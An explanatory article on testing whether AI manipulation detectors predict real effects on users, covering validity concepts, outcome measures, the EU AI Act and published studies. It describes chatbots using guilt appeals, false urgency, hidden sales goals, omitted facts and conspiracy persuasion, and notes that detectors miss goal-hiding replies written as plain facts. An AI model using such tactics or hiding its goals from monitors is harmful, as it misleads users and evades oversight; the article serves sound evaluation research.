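# Validating manipulation detectors against measured effects on users

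## What a manipulation detector reports and what it leaves unmeasured

A manipulation detector is a program, usually a prompted or trained language model, that labels or scores manipulative tactics in the messages an AI chatbot sends to a person. AI developers run such detectors to estimate how often a model produces these tactics. Outside auditors, such as a consumer-protection body with transcripts from complaints, could use them to screen conversations without access to the model. Manipulation here means influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which gives the person facts and arguments and leaves them free to weigh both. A detector's output describes text, so validating it against effects on users means checking whether its scores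 track changes measured in the people who had the conversations.

In an invented case, a shopper asks a store's chatbot whether to buy an extended warranty for a laptop. The reply gives her ten minutes to take the offer, though the price will be the same next week. A detector flags the message for false urgency, and she leaves without buying the warranty. A second shopper asks the same chatbot the same question and gets a calm, accurate list of the repairs the warranty covers. The list leaves out that the manufacturer's guarantee already covers all of them for the same two years. The detector flags nothing, and he pays $180 for protection he already has. Judging by the flags, the first conversation was worse, even though only the second shopper lost money.

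### How a detector produces a score

Most detectors start from a list of manipulative cues, meaning tactics visible in the text. Akbulut and colleagues used eight: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, "othering and maligning" (casting some group as bad outsiders), sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user, and sowing doubt about the user's own perception. Each cue has a written definition. False urgency, for example, roughly means pressing someone to decide or act by stressing a short time limit or creating a sense of scarcity.

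In a typical setup, the definitions go into the prompt of a second language model, the judge, often with a few labelled examples. The judge takes the chatbot's replies one at a time and returns a yes or no for each cue. Akbulut and colleagues combined these answers by dividing the number of replies containing at least one cue by the number of all replies in an experimental condition, and did the same for each cue separately. The same rates can be calculated for a single conversation. If a chatbot sends ten replies, with false urgency in the third and seventh and an appeal to guilt in the seventh, the overall rate is 0.2, the rate for urgency is 0.2 and the rate for guilt is 0.1. A cruder total records only whether the conversation contains any cue, so it gives this conversation the same score as one with cues in all ten replies. Choosing a total therefore involves a guess about what matters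 to the user.

Other detectors learn from labelled examples instead of following a prompt. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service assistants with a sales goal hidden in their instructions, replying to customers who had just disclosed, for example, that money was tight. Two language models labelled each reply, and one of their prompts had them check whether each sentence used the disclosure as leverage. The researchers then trained smaller models on the labels. Given the customer's message and the reply, the best of these distinguished exploitative sales pushes from ordinary ones with 83% accuracy. Language models that were only prompted averaged at most 62%. A detector trained this way learns to reproduce its labels, so it will tend to miss whatever they miss.

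Some of what makes a message manipulative is not in the transcript. A judge that sees only the conversation cannot check whether the ten-minute deadline was real. The written definition of false urgency also does not strictly require the deadline to be false, so an honest "sale ends tonight" could be flagged too. None of the eight cues covers leaving out a fact, which was the only problem in the second shopper's case.

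Trained detectors also did poorly on plain facts. Jiang and colleagues had assistants hide their sales goal by writing only plain facts, then tested whether a detector trained on open sales pushes could tell these replies from pushes that models make with no such goal. It scored 48% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Training on other ways of hiding a goal raised the score to about 80%, so the replies did contain a signal that a detector could learn. Detectors did better on a related question, separating exploitative pushes from ordinary ones in these plain-facts replies at about 91% on the same measure.

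### The chain from cue to harm

A manipulation detector measures whether a manipulative cue is present in the chatbot's messages, sometimes using the user's messages as context. For the cue to harm the user, several more steps have to follow, any of which may not happen. The user has to take in the cue, whether or not they recognise it as a tactic. It then has to change a belief, the changed belief has to lead to a choice, and the choice has to leave the user worse off than they would otherwise have been. The detector doesn't measure these later steps, because they happen in the user's head or after the conversation ends.

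Transcripts hold some evidence about how users respond. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studied conversations in which a chatbot tried to talk people into a negative belief. It coded all 1,927 user turns from 238 conversations and sorted the responses into 16 strategies, which range from going along with the chatbot to rebutting its arguments or confronting it about its intentions. A detector that scores only the chatbot's turns ignores this evidence. But even the user's turns are weak evidence of belief, because people write "OK, thanks" to end a conversation, and people who argue back are sometimes persuaded later.

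Recognising a tactic may also be separate from resisting it. A shopper can recognise a fake countdown as fake and still buy because she worries about the small chance that it is real. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment that allowed for this possibility by recording separately whether participants recognised a suspicious turn and whether they went on to follow the recommendation in it. If recognition and resistance are separate, a user's complaint that a chatbot was pushy is weak evidence of whether the push worked, and so is the absence of a complaint.

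The last link requires a judgement about the person's interests. A chatbot might exaggerate the risks of skipping a dental check-up, and the frightened user might book one that was years overdue. The manipulation succeeded, but the user is probably better off. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by trying to subvert someone's reasoning, and on their account manipulation always involves it, even when it fails. Outcome harm requires the attempt to change the person's beliefs or behaviour in a way that goes against their own interest. On this view, the detector was right to flag the first shopper's conversation because the chatbot did try to rush her, but she did not suffer outcome harm.

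Suppose a cue is present, and each of the four later events happens half the time, given the one before it. Then one flagged conversation in sixteen ends in harm by this route. These figures are invented, and the real ones surely differ by topic and user. They may also differ by cue, since a tactic that irritates people could make them less likely to do what the chatbot urges. Harm can also occur without any listed cue, as it did for the second shopper. Flagged conversations that end without harm and harmful conversations that are not flagged both weaken the relation between flags and harm.

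### Agreement with human labels and criterion validity

Researchers usually check a detector by comparing its output with human judgements of the same text. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that this is the standard procedure for all kinds of language-model judges, whether the comparison uses ratings, rankings, preferences or labels.

Detectors can appear to match human labels very well. Jiang and colleagues had two people label 300 replies by hand and compared these labels with the ones their two judges agreed on. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for whether a reply pushed the hidden goal and 0.89 for whether it exploited the customer's disclosure. These figures cover only the 252 replies on which the two people agreed with each other, so they exclude the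 hardest cases. Over all 300 replies, the two people's agreement with each other on exploitation was 0.69.

Akbulut and colleagues tested easy and hard cases separately. Their judge's accuracy was 0.948 on clear examples labelled by outside experts. It fell to 0.573 against two lay labellers on a challenge set, which contained many borderline cases because it was drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. It is unclear whether the lay labellers were right, since people disagree about what counts as a guilt appeal in borderline cases. When experts relabelled a small sample, they agreed weakly with the judge (0.15 on a scale like kappa's) and slightly less than chance with the lay labellers.

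Even if all of this were fixed and the detector agreed almost perfectly with humans, its labels might still be unrelated to what happens to users. Testing for a relationship requires a criterion, which is an outcome measured independently of the detector. Criterion validity is the degree to which the detector's scores track or predict that outcome.

Here is an invented example of the first without the second. A detector flags 100 of 200 conversations. Human labellers also mark 100 as manipulative, including 95 that the detector flagged. The detector and the labellers agree on 95% of the conversations, for a kappa of 0.90, which is about as high as any in the published work above. The researchers then follow up with the 200 users and record who made a worse choice.

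| | User made a worse choice | User did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector flagged the conversation** | 20 | 80 |
| **Detector did not flag it** | 20 | 80 |

One user in five made a worse choice after a conversation, whether or not the detector flagged it, so the flag does not help predict the outcome. Improving the detector's agreement with the labellers would not help, because a detector that matched them on every conversation would only have the same criterion validity as their labels. If the first column had read 35 and 5, the detector would have had the same kappa but would have been a useful predictor.

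Label agreement therefore cannot show whether a detector predicts effects on users, and published evidence suggests that a detector may match the labels without predicting those effects. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found mostly near-zero correlations between published detectors' scores and belief change. They conclude that such judges are "linguistic classifiers" and not "behavioral predictors", adding that manipulative text can leave a belief unchanged and that subtle steering can change one without triggering a detector. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that how often a model produces cues does not consistently predict how much it influences people. Jiang and colleagues state that their labels measure what the assistant wrote, and that finding out whether customers follow it would require studies with people.

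### Concurrent, predictive and incremental validity

The vocabulary for this problem comes from psychological testing. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out the resulting distinctions in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which psychologists still use. In a criterion-oriented study, as they describe it, the investigator gives people a test, independently measures an outcome of interest in the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. The content of the test hardly matters. For example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

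A correlation between a test and a criterion shows concurrent validity if the criterion is measured at about the same time as the test, and predictive validity if it is measured later. For a manipulation detector, the delay is counted from the conversation, because the detector can be run on a stored transcript years afterwards. Comparing flags with a belief rating taken as the chat ends is therefore a concurrent study, while a predictive study might check whether the shopper still has the warranty three months later and whether he regrets buying it. A detector could do well in the first study and poorly in the second if most belief shifts fade within a week.

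Agreement with human labels is a form of concurrent validation, which Cronbach and Meehl describe for cases where one test is meant to replace another, such as a multiple-choice spelling test in place of dictation. A detector that matches human labellers can stand in for them, but the match is not evidence about how users are affected.

They also warn that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test it is used to check. In their example, a psychiatrist rates a patient as compulsively rigid, partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. If a drawing test for rigidity disagrees with that rating, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Human labels of manipulation can have the same problem, since the labeller is interpreting the same few sentences that the detector scores. A carelessly chosen outcome measure can also be no more valid than the detector.

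*The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, a 2003 review by Hunsley and Meyer, credits the idea of incremental validity to the psychologist Lee Sechrest. He argued in 1963 that a test in practical use should do more than beat chance. It should improve on predictions made from information that is already cheap and easy to get. For a manipulation detector, that information includes what the user believed beforehand and how long the conversation ran. Long conversations give a chatbot more chances to produce a cue and more chances to change someone's mind by ordinary argument, so flags and belief shifts could rise together even if the cues had no effect.

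The usual check is to predict the outcome from the simple information first, then add the detector's score and see how much the prediction improves:

increment = R²(prior belief, length, detector score) − R²(prior belief, length)

R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the prediction accounts for. Suppose prior belief and length account for 20% of the variation in belief shift, and adding the detector's score raises this to 20.5%. The detector has added half a percentage point, even if its score alone has a correlation of 0.3 with belief shift. Hunsley and Meyer describe a real case from intelligence testing. Children's average scores across subtests predicted their achievement in reading and mathematics, and adding how much each child's scores varied around that average did not significantly improve the prediction.

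Hunsley and Meyer note that when very few people experience an outcome, even a valid test is likely to add only a tiny amount to what the base rate already predicts. A detector meant to predict serious financial or psychological harm would face this problem, because such harm presumably follows only a small fraction of conversations.

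## Deciding which claim the detector's score is meant to support

Whether a study counts against a detector depends on what people take its score to show. In the invented table above, flagged and unflagged users did equally badly. That result would discredit a detector offered as a predictor of bad choices, but not one offered only as a record of what the chatbot tried to do.

### Four claims

Suppose a woman opens a language-learning app to cancel her subscription. The app's chatbot replies, "I was up all night preparing your lessons. Are you really going to let me down?" She cancels anyway, and a detector flags the reply for an appeal to guilt. A reader could take the flag to support any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

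| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot attempted manipulation | The reply presses her to feel guilt she has no reason to feel, and such replies become rarer when the developer removes the instruction to keep subscribers | The guilt was warranted, or the detector misread the reply |
| The attempt changed a belief | People who get the reply are more likely to think that cancelling would be wrong than similar people who don't get it | The two groups believe the same things |
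| It changed a choice | More of the people who get the reply keep paying | The same share of each group keeps paying |
| It harmed the person | People who get the reply end up poorer or more distressed than they would have been | They end up no worse off, or better off |

The last three claims are about what would have happened without the reply, so a single conversation can't settle them. Even if the woman had kept her subscription, she might have been wavering already. Finding no difference between the groups counts against a claim only if the study was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

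A later claim can be true even when an earlier one is false. A choice can change while beliefs stay the same, as in an example from Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996). Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food, although it is Gretel's turn to pick the restaurant. Gretel already knows what he wants. The sulking works by making her give his preference more weight than she should, and a questionnaire about her beliefs could miss that. Harm can also occur without a changed choice, since the woman might still cancel her subscription but feel guilty about it all evening.

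### Why a failed attempt might still count

Noggle's article contains one of the clearest arguments for judging manipulation by the attempt rather than its result. He begins with eight cases, including a swindler who poses as a police officer and Satan tempting the fasting Christ to turn stones into bread. Noggle counts the temptation as manipulation even though it fails. He argues that all eight cases involve an attempt to lead someone astray. On his account, to act manipulatively is to try to give someone a false or irrelevant belief, a desire that conflicts with what she thinks she has most reason to do, or an emotion out of proportion to the situation. He compares this to lying, which also depends on what the speaker is trying to do, so that a lie is still a lie even if nobody believes it.

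He also thinks the wrong lies in the attempt. People try to reason from true beliefs and to feel what their situation calls for, and someone who sets out to thwart those efforts fails to respect them as persons. Harm can't be the whole explanation, because manipulation sometimes helps its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a man who manipulates a woman out of returning to an abusive partner. The man may have been justified on balance, but finding an honest way would still have been better.

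El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, add practical reasons for focusing on process harm in AI systems. People agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than that a particular outcome is bad. Encouragement to count calories, for example, can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Developers can also act on a model's messages immediately, whereas outcomes have many causes that are hard to separate. They also argue that manipulation makes poor choices more likely, so reducing it should prevent some outcome harm as well. This last reason is a prediction that studies of users could prove wrong, but the other two would still hold if they did.

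If the score is a claim about attempts, evidence that the flagged replies were not attempts would refute the detector, but a study that finds no effect on users would not. Noggle's account makes such evidence hard to gather, and it also creates a problem for detectors that work from a list of cues. He rejects definitions that list inherently manipulative tactics, because the same tactic can mislead one person and help another to see clearly. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail may sincerely want the listener to give their suffering its proper weight, and a guilt appeal to a person who has broken a promise may be just as sincere. A list can also leave out forms of manipulation. Noggle counts deliberately omitting a relevant fact as manipulation, so the chatbot that left out the laptop guarantee may have manipulated its customer without producing any of the eight cues.

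Intent is the harder problem. Noggle writes that to know whether Smith manipulates Jones into anger, an observer would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and how he expects his own actions to change that. It is unclear what would correspond to these thoughts in a chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses. Philosophers could drop the requirement of intent, or say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. They could also define manipulation as influence without care for whether it gives the person good reasons, or blame the designer for taking too little care to prevent it.

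A study can make some progress without choosing among these. If guilt appeals in cancellation chats nearly disappear once the developer removes the instruction to keep subscribers, the appeals probably served that goal. Akbulut and colleagues made a related comparison between a model told to use manipulative cues and one given a covert goal but not told to use them.

Not everyone accepts that a failed attempt is manipulation, or that manipulation is usually wrong. Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) summarises the political theorist Alan Ware's view that A has manipulated B only if A successfully changed B's values, choices or reasons. Some of this disagreement is verbal, since "she was manipulated" implies success and "it acted manipulatively" does not, but it still matters for how a developer words a flag. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not typically bad,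 because much of it just smooths social life. Philosophers, at least, may therefore agree less about process harm than El-Sayed and colleagues suggest, though few people would defend the chatbot's story about its sleepless night.

### Why effects might be what matters

Most people who ask whether a chatbot is dangerous want to know what it does to its users. Suppose an auditor has time to investigate only one of two chatbots. The first produces manipulative cues in 30% of its replies and the second in 5%. If the rate of cues is unrelated to harm, choosing the first chatbot is no more likely than a coin toss to find the one that hurts more people. It might even be less likely to, if the second chatbot produces few cues because its developer trained it to sell by leaving out information.

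Harm can also occur without manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI system that uses sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, after which the person could develop an eating disorder. A perfect manipulation detector would not flag that conversation. They also argue that outcomes are hard to measure, which is a good reason to collect evidence about messages first, but not a reason to treat a count of manipulative messages as a measure of harm.

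The law gives this view practical weight. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits the sale, deployment or use of an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

- The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
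- People thereby take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is "reasonably likely to cause", significant harm to them or to someone else.

A flag is relevant to the first condition. The second and third correspond roughly to the claim about choices, and the fourth to the claim about harm.

The European Commission explains its reading of Article 5 in guidelines first published in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Commission still used them as its reference in May 2026, when it reviewed the prohibitions in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most member states consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibitions,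 partly because enforcement would begin only on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' summary, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

The guidelines make the test less dependent on proven damage than it first appears. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the practice need only be likely or able to produce the distorting effect. One woman's resistance to a guilt appeal would therefore not clear the app, because a regulator could ask how the same reply is likely to affect other subscribers. The provider's intentions also matter less than they do for Noggle. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even if the provider never meant to cause harm, although it does not cover incidental results where the provider took appropriate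 precautions.

Other parts of the guidelines are demanding. The Commission looks for a plausible causal link from the technique through the changed behaviour to the harm. A minor influence on behaviour is not enough, and an emotional appeal falls outside the ban if the system is transparent and its information accurate. Whether harm is significant depends on factors such as how severe it is, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the person was. The threshold probably lies somewhere between a customer's wasted $180 and the loss of someone's life savings.

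Researchers can test only part of this by experiment. Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief and behaviour that fall short of significant harm, mainly because inflicting real harm on participants would be unethical. They also argue that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines require a material and significant effect on the individual in each case, so a system could cause this kind of cumulative harm and still be legal under this article.

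### A guilt appeal that fails

The case of the woman who cancelled her language app is a useful test because the two sides can agree on what happened. The chatbot appealed to guilt, she had nothing to feel guilty about, and she cancelled without losing any money. Suppose she also forgot the reply within a minute. Someone concerned with process harm would still count the reply as a wrong and want the developer to get rid of it, while someone concerned with outcomes would record no harm.

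More data may not settle their disagreement, because it is about what the score may be used for. The company could send the guilt appeal to 1,000 randomly chosen subscribers who are trying to cancel and a plain confirmation to another 1,000. If 50 people in each group kept paying, the first person could accept this result and go on counting guilt appeals, but could no longer say that the flags identify replies that keep people paying. The second could accept that every flag correctly described the text and still refuse to rank apps by the flags.

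The outcome view has a problem if the appeal backfires. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which guilt makes people more likely to agree while anger sometimes makes them argue back, and a clumsy guilt trip could easily cause anger. Suppose that only 30 of the people who get the appeal keep paying, compared with 50 of the others, and that everyone who stays is wasting money. If only outcomes counted, the guilt trip would be the better reply. Hardly anyone would advise the company to use it for that reason, which suggests that most people care at least somewhat about the attempt. They can still want to know which apps cost users the most.

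A developer who wants to block guilt appeals, or to report how often a model makes them, needs support only for the claim about attempts. A consumer body that wants to rank apps by how well they trap subscribers needs support for the claim about choices. To say that the apps hurt people, it also needs evidence of harm. How strong the evidence must be for each use is a separate question.

### Writing the claim down

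Researchers can prevent much of this confusion by stating the claim before they collect data. One sentence is enough: *in this population and for this exposure, this detector's scores track this outcome over this time span well enough for this use*. The table fills in the six parts for two studies of the language app.

| | Claim about attempts | Claim about choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector** | The guilt cue only, with a named judge model and a fixed prompt | The same |
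| **Population** | Cancellation chats in English | Adult subscribers who open the chat to cancel |
| **Exposure** | Replies written with and without an instruction to keep subscribers | At least one guilt appeal, compared with a plain confirmation |
| **Outcome** | Whether experts who have not seen the flags judge that the reply presses for unwarranted guilt | Whether the person is still paying |
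| **Time span** | The conversation | 30 days after the chat |
| **Intended use** | Reporting how often the model makes such attempts | Ranking apps by how far their replies keep people paying |

A developer that has run only the first study also has to run the second before using the same scores to rank apps.

Writing the claim down early also guards against chance findings. A team that tests eight cues against four outcomes has 32 correlations. Even if no cue is related to any outcome, the team should expect one or two of the 32 to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The team could easily present one of those afterwards as the claim the study was meant to test.

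## Choosing outcomes for beliefs, choices and wellbeing

The outcome in the language-app study was whether a subscriber was still paying after 30 days. A detector's flags could predict how guilty people felt after cancelling even if they didn't predict who kept paying, so the choice of outcome can change whether the detector appears valid. The main options are belief ratings, stated intentions, real choices, time spent and wellbeing questionnaires.

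### Belief ratings

In the usual design, a person rates a statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), talks to a chatbot, and rates the statement again. The belief shift is the second rating minus the first. Shen and colleagues used this design with 1,035 people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice. People who asked whether to start investing, for example, rated the statement that investing more money, "even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial". The researchers preferred a slider to a scale with a few fixed points because it detects small changes and gives people with strong opinions more room to change their ratings.

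A second belief rating taken minutes after the chat can't show whether the change will last. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue either for it or against it. One participant put the chance that the government sprays chemtrails to control behaviour at 49 before the chat and at 99 after it. A second chatbot then corrected the first one's false claims, and the participant's rating fell to 10. Researchers are ethically required to make such corrections, but doing so prevents them from measuring how long the uncorrected belief would have lasted.

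### Intentions and choices

Researchers can also ask people what they would do. This is cheap and safe, since nobody has to buy a bad investment, but people lose nothing by giving an answer they wouldn't act on.

Intentions can also diverge from beliefs. In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the chat, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory changed these shares much less. Claude Opus 4.6, one of four models in the study, raised belief by 23 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 17 when it argued against. Yet when it argued for the theory, the share who would post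 in favour rose by only 9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. If so, a detector could predict belief shifts well but predict poorly what users tell others.

Researchers can use a follow-up survey to ask people what they did. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), an earlier study found that people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Such reports depend on people remembering what they did, describing it honestly and knowing that the advice was the reason.

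Observed choices avoid some of these problems. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots urge UK adults to sign real petitions. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. In the second of two experiments, signing was 19.7 percentage points higher among people urged to sign than among people who had chatted about something neutral. The first experiment also let people donate part of a bonus payment, and the persuasive chats raised the average donation by 8 pence.

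The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support but the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

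These correlations are imprecise. With only 15 points, the first result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. They also compare experimental conditions, not individuals. Among individuals, Costello and colleagues found correlations of 0.41 and 0.34 between changes in belief and changes in posting. Beliefs could therefore be a fair guide to which users will act, even if they are a poor guide to which chatbot will get more people to act. The two kinds of outcome can also agree about chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI's advantage over human persuaders extended from attitudes to real-money donations, in a contest with professional canvassers.

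Even a real choice is not necessarily harmful. Someone who gives 8 pence more to a charity she likes is not meaningfully worse off. Akbulut and colleagues' petition, donation and investment tasks also need an account of which choice was bad for the participant.

### Time spent and wellbeing scales

Time spent, which companies record automatically, doesn't show on its own whether a user was manipulated. A log can show the same two hours for a student practising French with a chatbot and for someone who stays up until 3 a.m. because the chatbot keeps begging her not to leave. Some manipulative tactics also shorten conversations, since false urgency can close a sale in a minute. Time is more informative alongside evidence of what the person wanted, such as how long she had planned to stay or how often she tried to say goodbye.

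Wellbeing scales come closer to measuring harm. A validated scale is a questionnaire that researchers have tested, for instance by checking that scores agree with other evidence of the same problem. On loneliness scales, people report how often they feel left out or lack companionship. Scales of emotional dependence cover things like distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and scales of problematic use cover failed attempts to cut down or neglected sleep and work.

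Most questions on wellbeing scales are about someone's life in general, so a ten-minute chat is unlikely to change the answers. The scales suit studies that last weeks, but even then the scores don't show which messages caused any harm. Lonely people may also seek out chatbots, so if heavy users are lonelier, they may have been so before their first conversation.

Ratings of how much people enjoy a chatbot can't replace these scales. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports four-week trials in which models that sought a relationship with the user became less appealing over time while signs of attachment grew.

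### From a belief shift to harm

To argue that a belief shift harmed someone, an analyst also has to establish which way the belief moved, whether it became less accurate, and whether the change goes against the person's interests.

Accuracy was relatively easy to judge for conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues ran each participant's theory through an automated fact-check, which rated 91% of them false, so a rise in belief was nearly always a move away from the truth. Accuracy is harder to judge for everyday advice. For example, Shen and colleagues used the statement that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. This is partly true, and no fact-checker could say whether someone who rates it 70 is better informed than someone who rates it 40.

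Checking the chatbot's individual sentences isn't enough. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, 6% of its claims in favour of the conspiracy theories were clearly false, compared with 23% without the instruction, but belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points on average. Like the chatbot that sold the laptop warranty, the model could mislead people by leaving things out.

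False beliefs don't always harm the people who hold them, so the accuracy of a belief and the person's interest are separate matters. A man who comes to believe that the moon landing was faked may live as he did before, but he may miss a cancer if he comes to believe that the mole on his back is harmless. The same shift can also help one person and hurt another, as advice to count calories can.

Researchers can ask about people's goals and circumstances before the conversation, or they can set a task in which one option is plainly worse, such as the same warranty at a higher price. With the second method, researchers can tell more clearly whether someone chose badly, but it only covers mistakes obvious enough to build into a task.

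### Signed and absolute shift

A signed belief shift gives the size and direction of the change, while an absolute shift gives only its size. Suppose a chatbot tries to raise four people's belief that high-risk investments are worthwhile, and a detector flags two of the conversations.

| Person | Flagged? | Before | After | Signed shift | Absolute shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 40 | 50 | +10 | 10 |
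| Ben | Yes | 55 | 65 | +10 | 10 |
| Chloe | No | 35 | 65 | +30 | 30 |
| Dev | No | 60 | 30 | −30 | 30 |

The flagged conversations look more influential than the others when shifts are signed (an average of +10 compared with 0), but less influential when shifts are absolute (10 compared with 30). The correlation between flags and belief shift is 0.23 for signed shifts and −1 for absolute shifts. Four people are far too few to draw conclusions from, but the same reversal can happen in a large sample if some people move sharply away from the belief the chatbot is promoting.

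The signed shift is usually the better choice for testing whether manipulation succeeded. Dev moved away from the chatbot's position, but by absolute shift he looks as persuaded as Chloe. An absolute shift can still be useful when nobody knows which way the chatbot was pushing, or when the worry is that the chatbot unsettles people in either direction.

Absolute shifts also grow with careless answers. If nobody changes their mind but everyone's second rating is randomly 8 points above or below the first, the average signed shift is about 0 and the average absolute shift is 8. A comparison group that has a neutral chat can show how much movement to expect from careless answers alone.

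The choice of outcome affects how to interpret the existing evidence. Shen and colleagues tested detectors mainly against absolute shift, which averaged 15.7 points, while the median signed shift was near zero. Shifts in opposite directions probably cancelled out in part, because some chatbots had harmful hidden goals, some had helpful ones and some had none. Still, the odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high for people whose chatbot had a harmful goal.

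A signed shift is only meaningful if a positive value always means the same thing. Costello and colleagues reversed the sign when the chatbot argued against a theory, so that a positive number meant the participant had moved towards the chatbot's side. They also reversed a few ratings because the statement on the slider favoured the official account.

### Why user approval is a poor criterion

Asking users whether they liked a conversation is much easier than measuring harm. The trouble is that people can like being misled. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, belief rose by 13.6 points among people whom the chatbot tried to talk into a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 points among those it tried to talk out of one. The first group gave the chatbot better ratings:

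| Rating | Talked into the theory | Talked out of it |
|---|---|---|
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Adversarial (−2) to collaborative (2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Trust in AI also rose slightly more in the first group, and the two groups rated the chatbot as about equally unbiased. The differences in the table appeared again in a second study with an ordinary version of GPT-4o. One pooled analysis in the paper shows the opposite, with higher ratings for the chatbot that argued against the theories. This conflicts with the paper's discussion, and it is unclear whether the later studies reversed the pattern or the sign is a mistake.

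One explanation for the higher ratings is that everyone in these studies already partly believed the theory, so a chatbot that argued for it was agreeing with them, while one that argued against it was telling them they might be wrong. If detectors were validated against user approval, the chatbot that spread false beliefs would look safer, and a detector that flagged it would seem mistaken.

Users also can't object to what they don't know. The shopper who bought the useless warranty would probably have given the chatbot five stars that afternoon, but his rating would be more informative after he had read the manufacturer's guarantee.

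### Outcomes read from the transcript

Companies have millions of transcripts but rarely know what happened to the users afterwards, so they may look for the outcome in the conversation itself. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, did this with 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, in December 2025. It looked for disempowerment, which it defines as someone ending up with inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

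Researchers studying Claude conversations separated potential disempowerment from actualised disempowerment. Potential means that a conversation could have this effect, for example because the chatbot confirms a user's delusion or the user asks it to make every decision. Actualised means that the transcript contains a sign that it happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me", while others had ended relationships because of a false belief. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Actualised distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.048% and of actions in 0.018%, and the researchers found no actualised distortion of value judgements. They think the actualised rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

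This distinction resembles the one between a flag and its effect, but the second label can't serve as a criterion for the first, because Claude Opus 4.5 assigned both after reading the same text. A novelist might, for example, type in the lines of a character who is convinced that his neighbours are spying on him. A judge that mistook the character's beliefs for the user's would find severe potential and then conclude that the user had adopted the delusion. The two labels would agree although nobody had been harmed. A short survey of the novelist would reveal the error, but a third label on the same transcript might well repeat it.

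The study's design also links the labels, because the judge looked for actualised disempowerment only in conversations it had already rated as having moderate or severe potential. The study therefore can't show whether actualised disempowerment was any less likely in conversations with little apparent potential.

People checked a sample of the labels, but they too were judging text. In the reported results, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. That is a fairly loose standard, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

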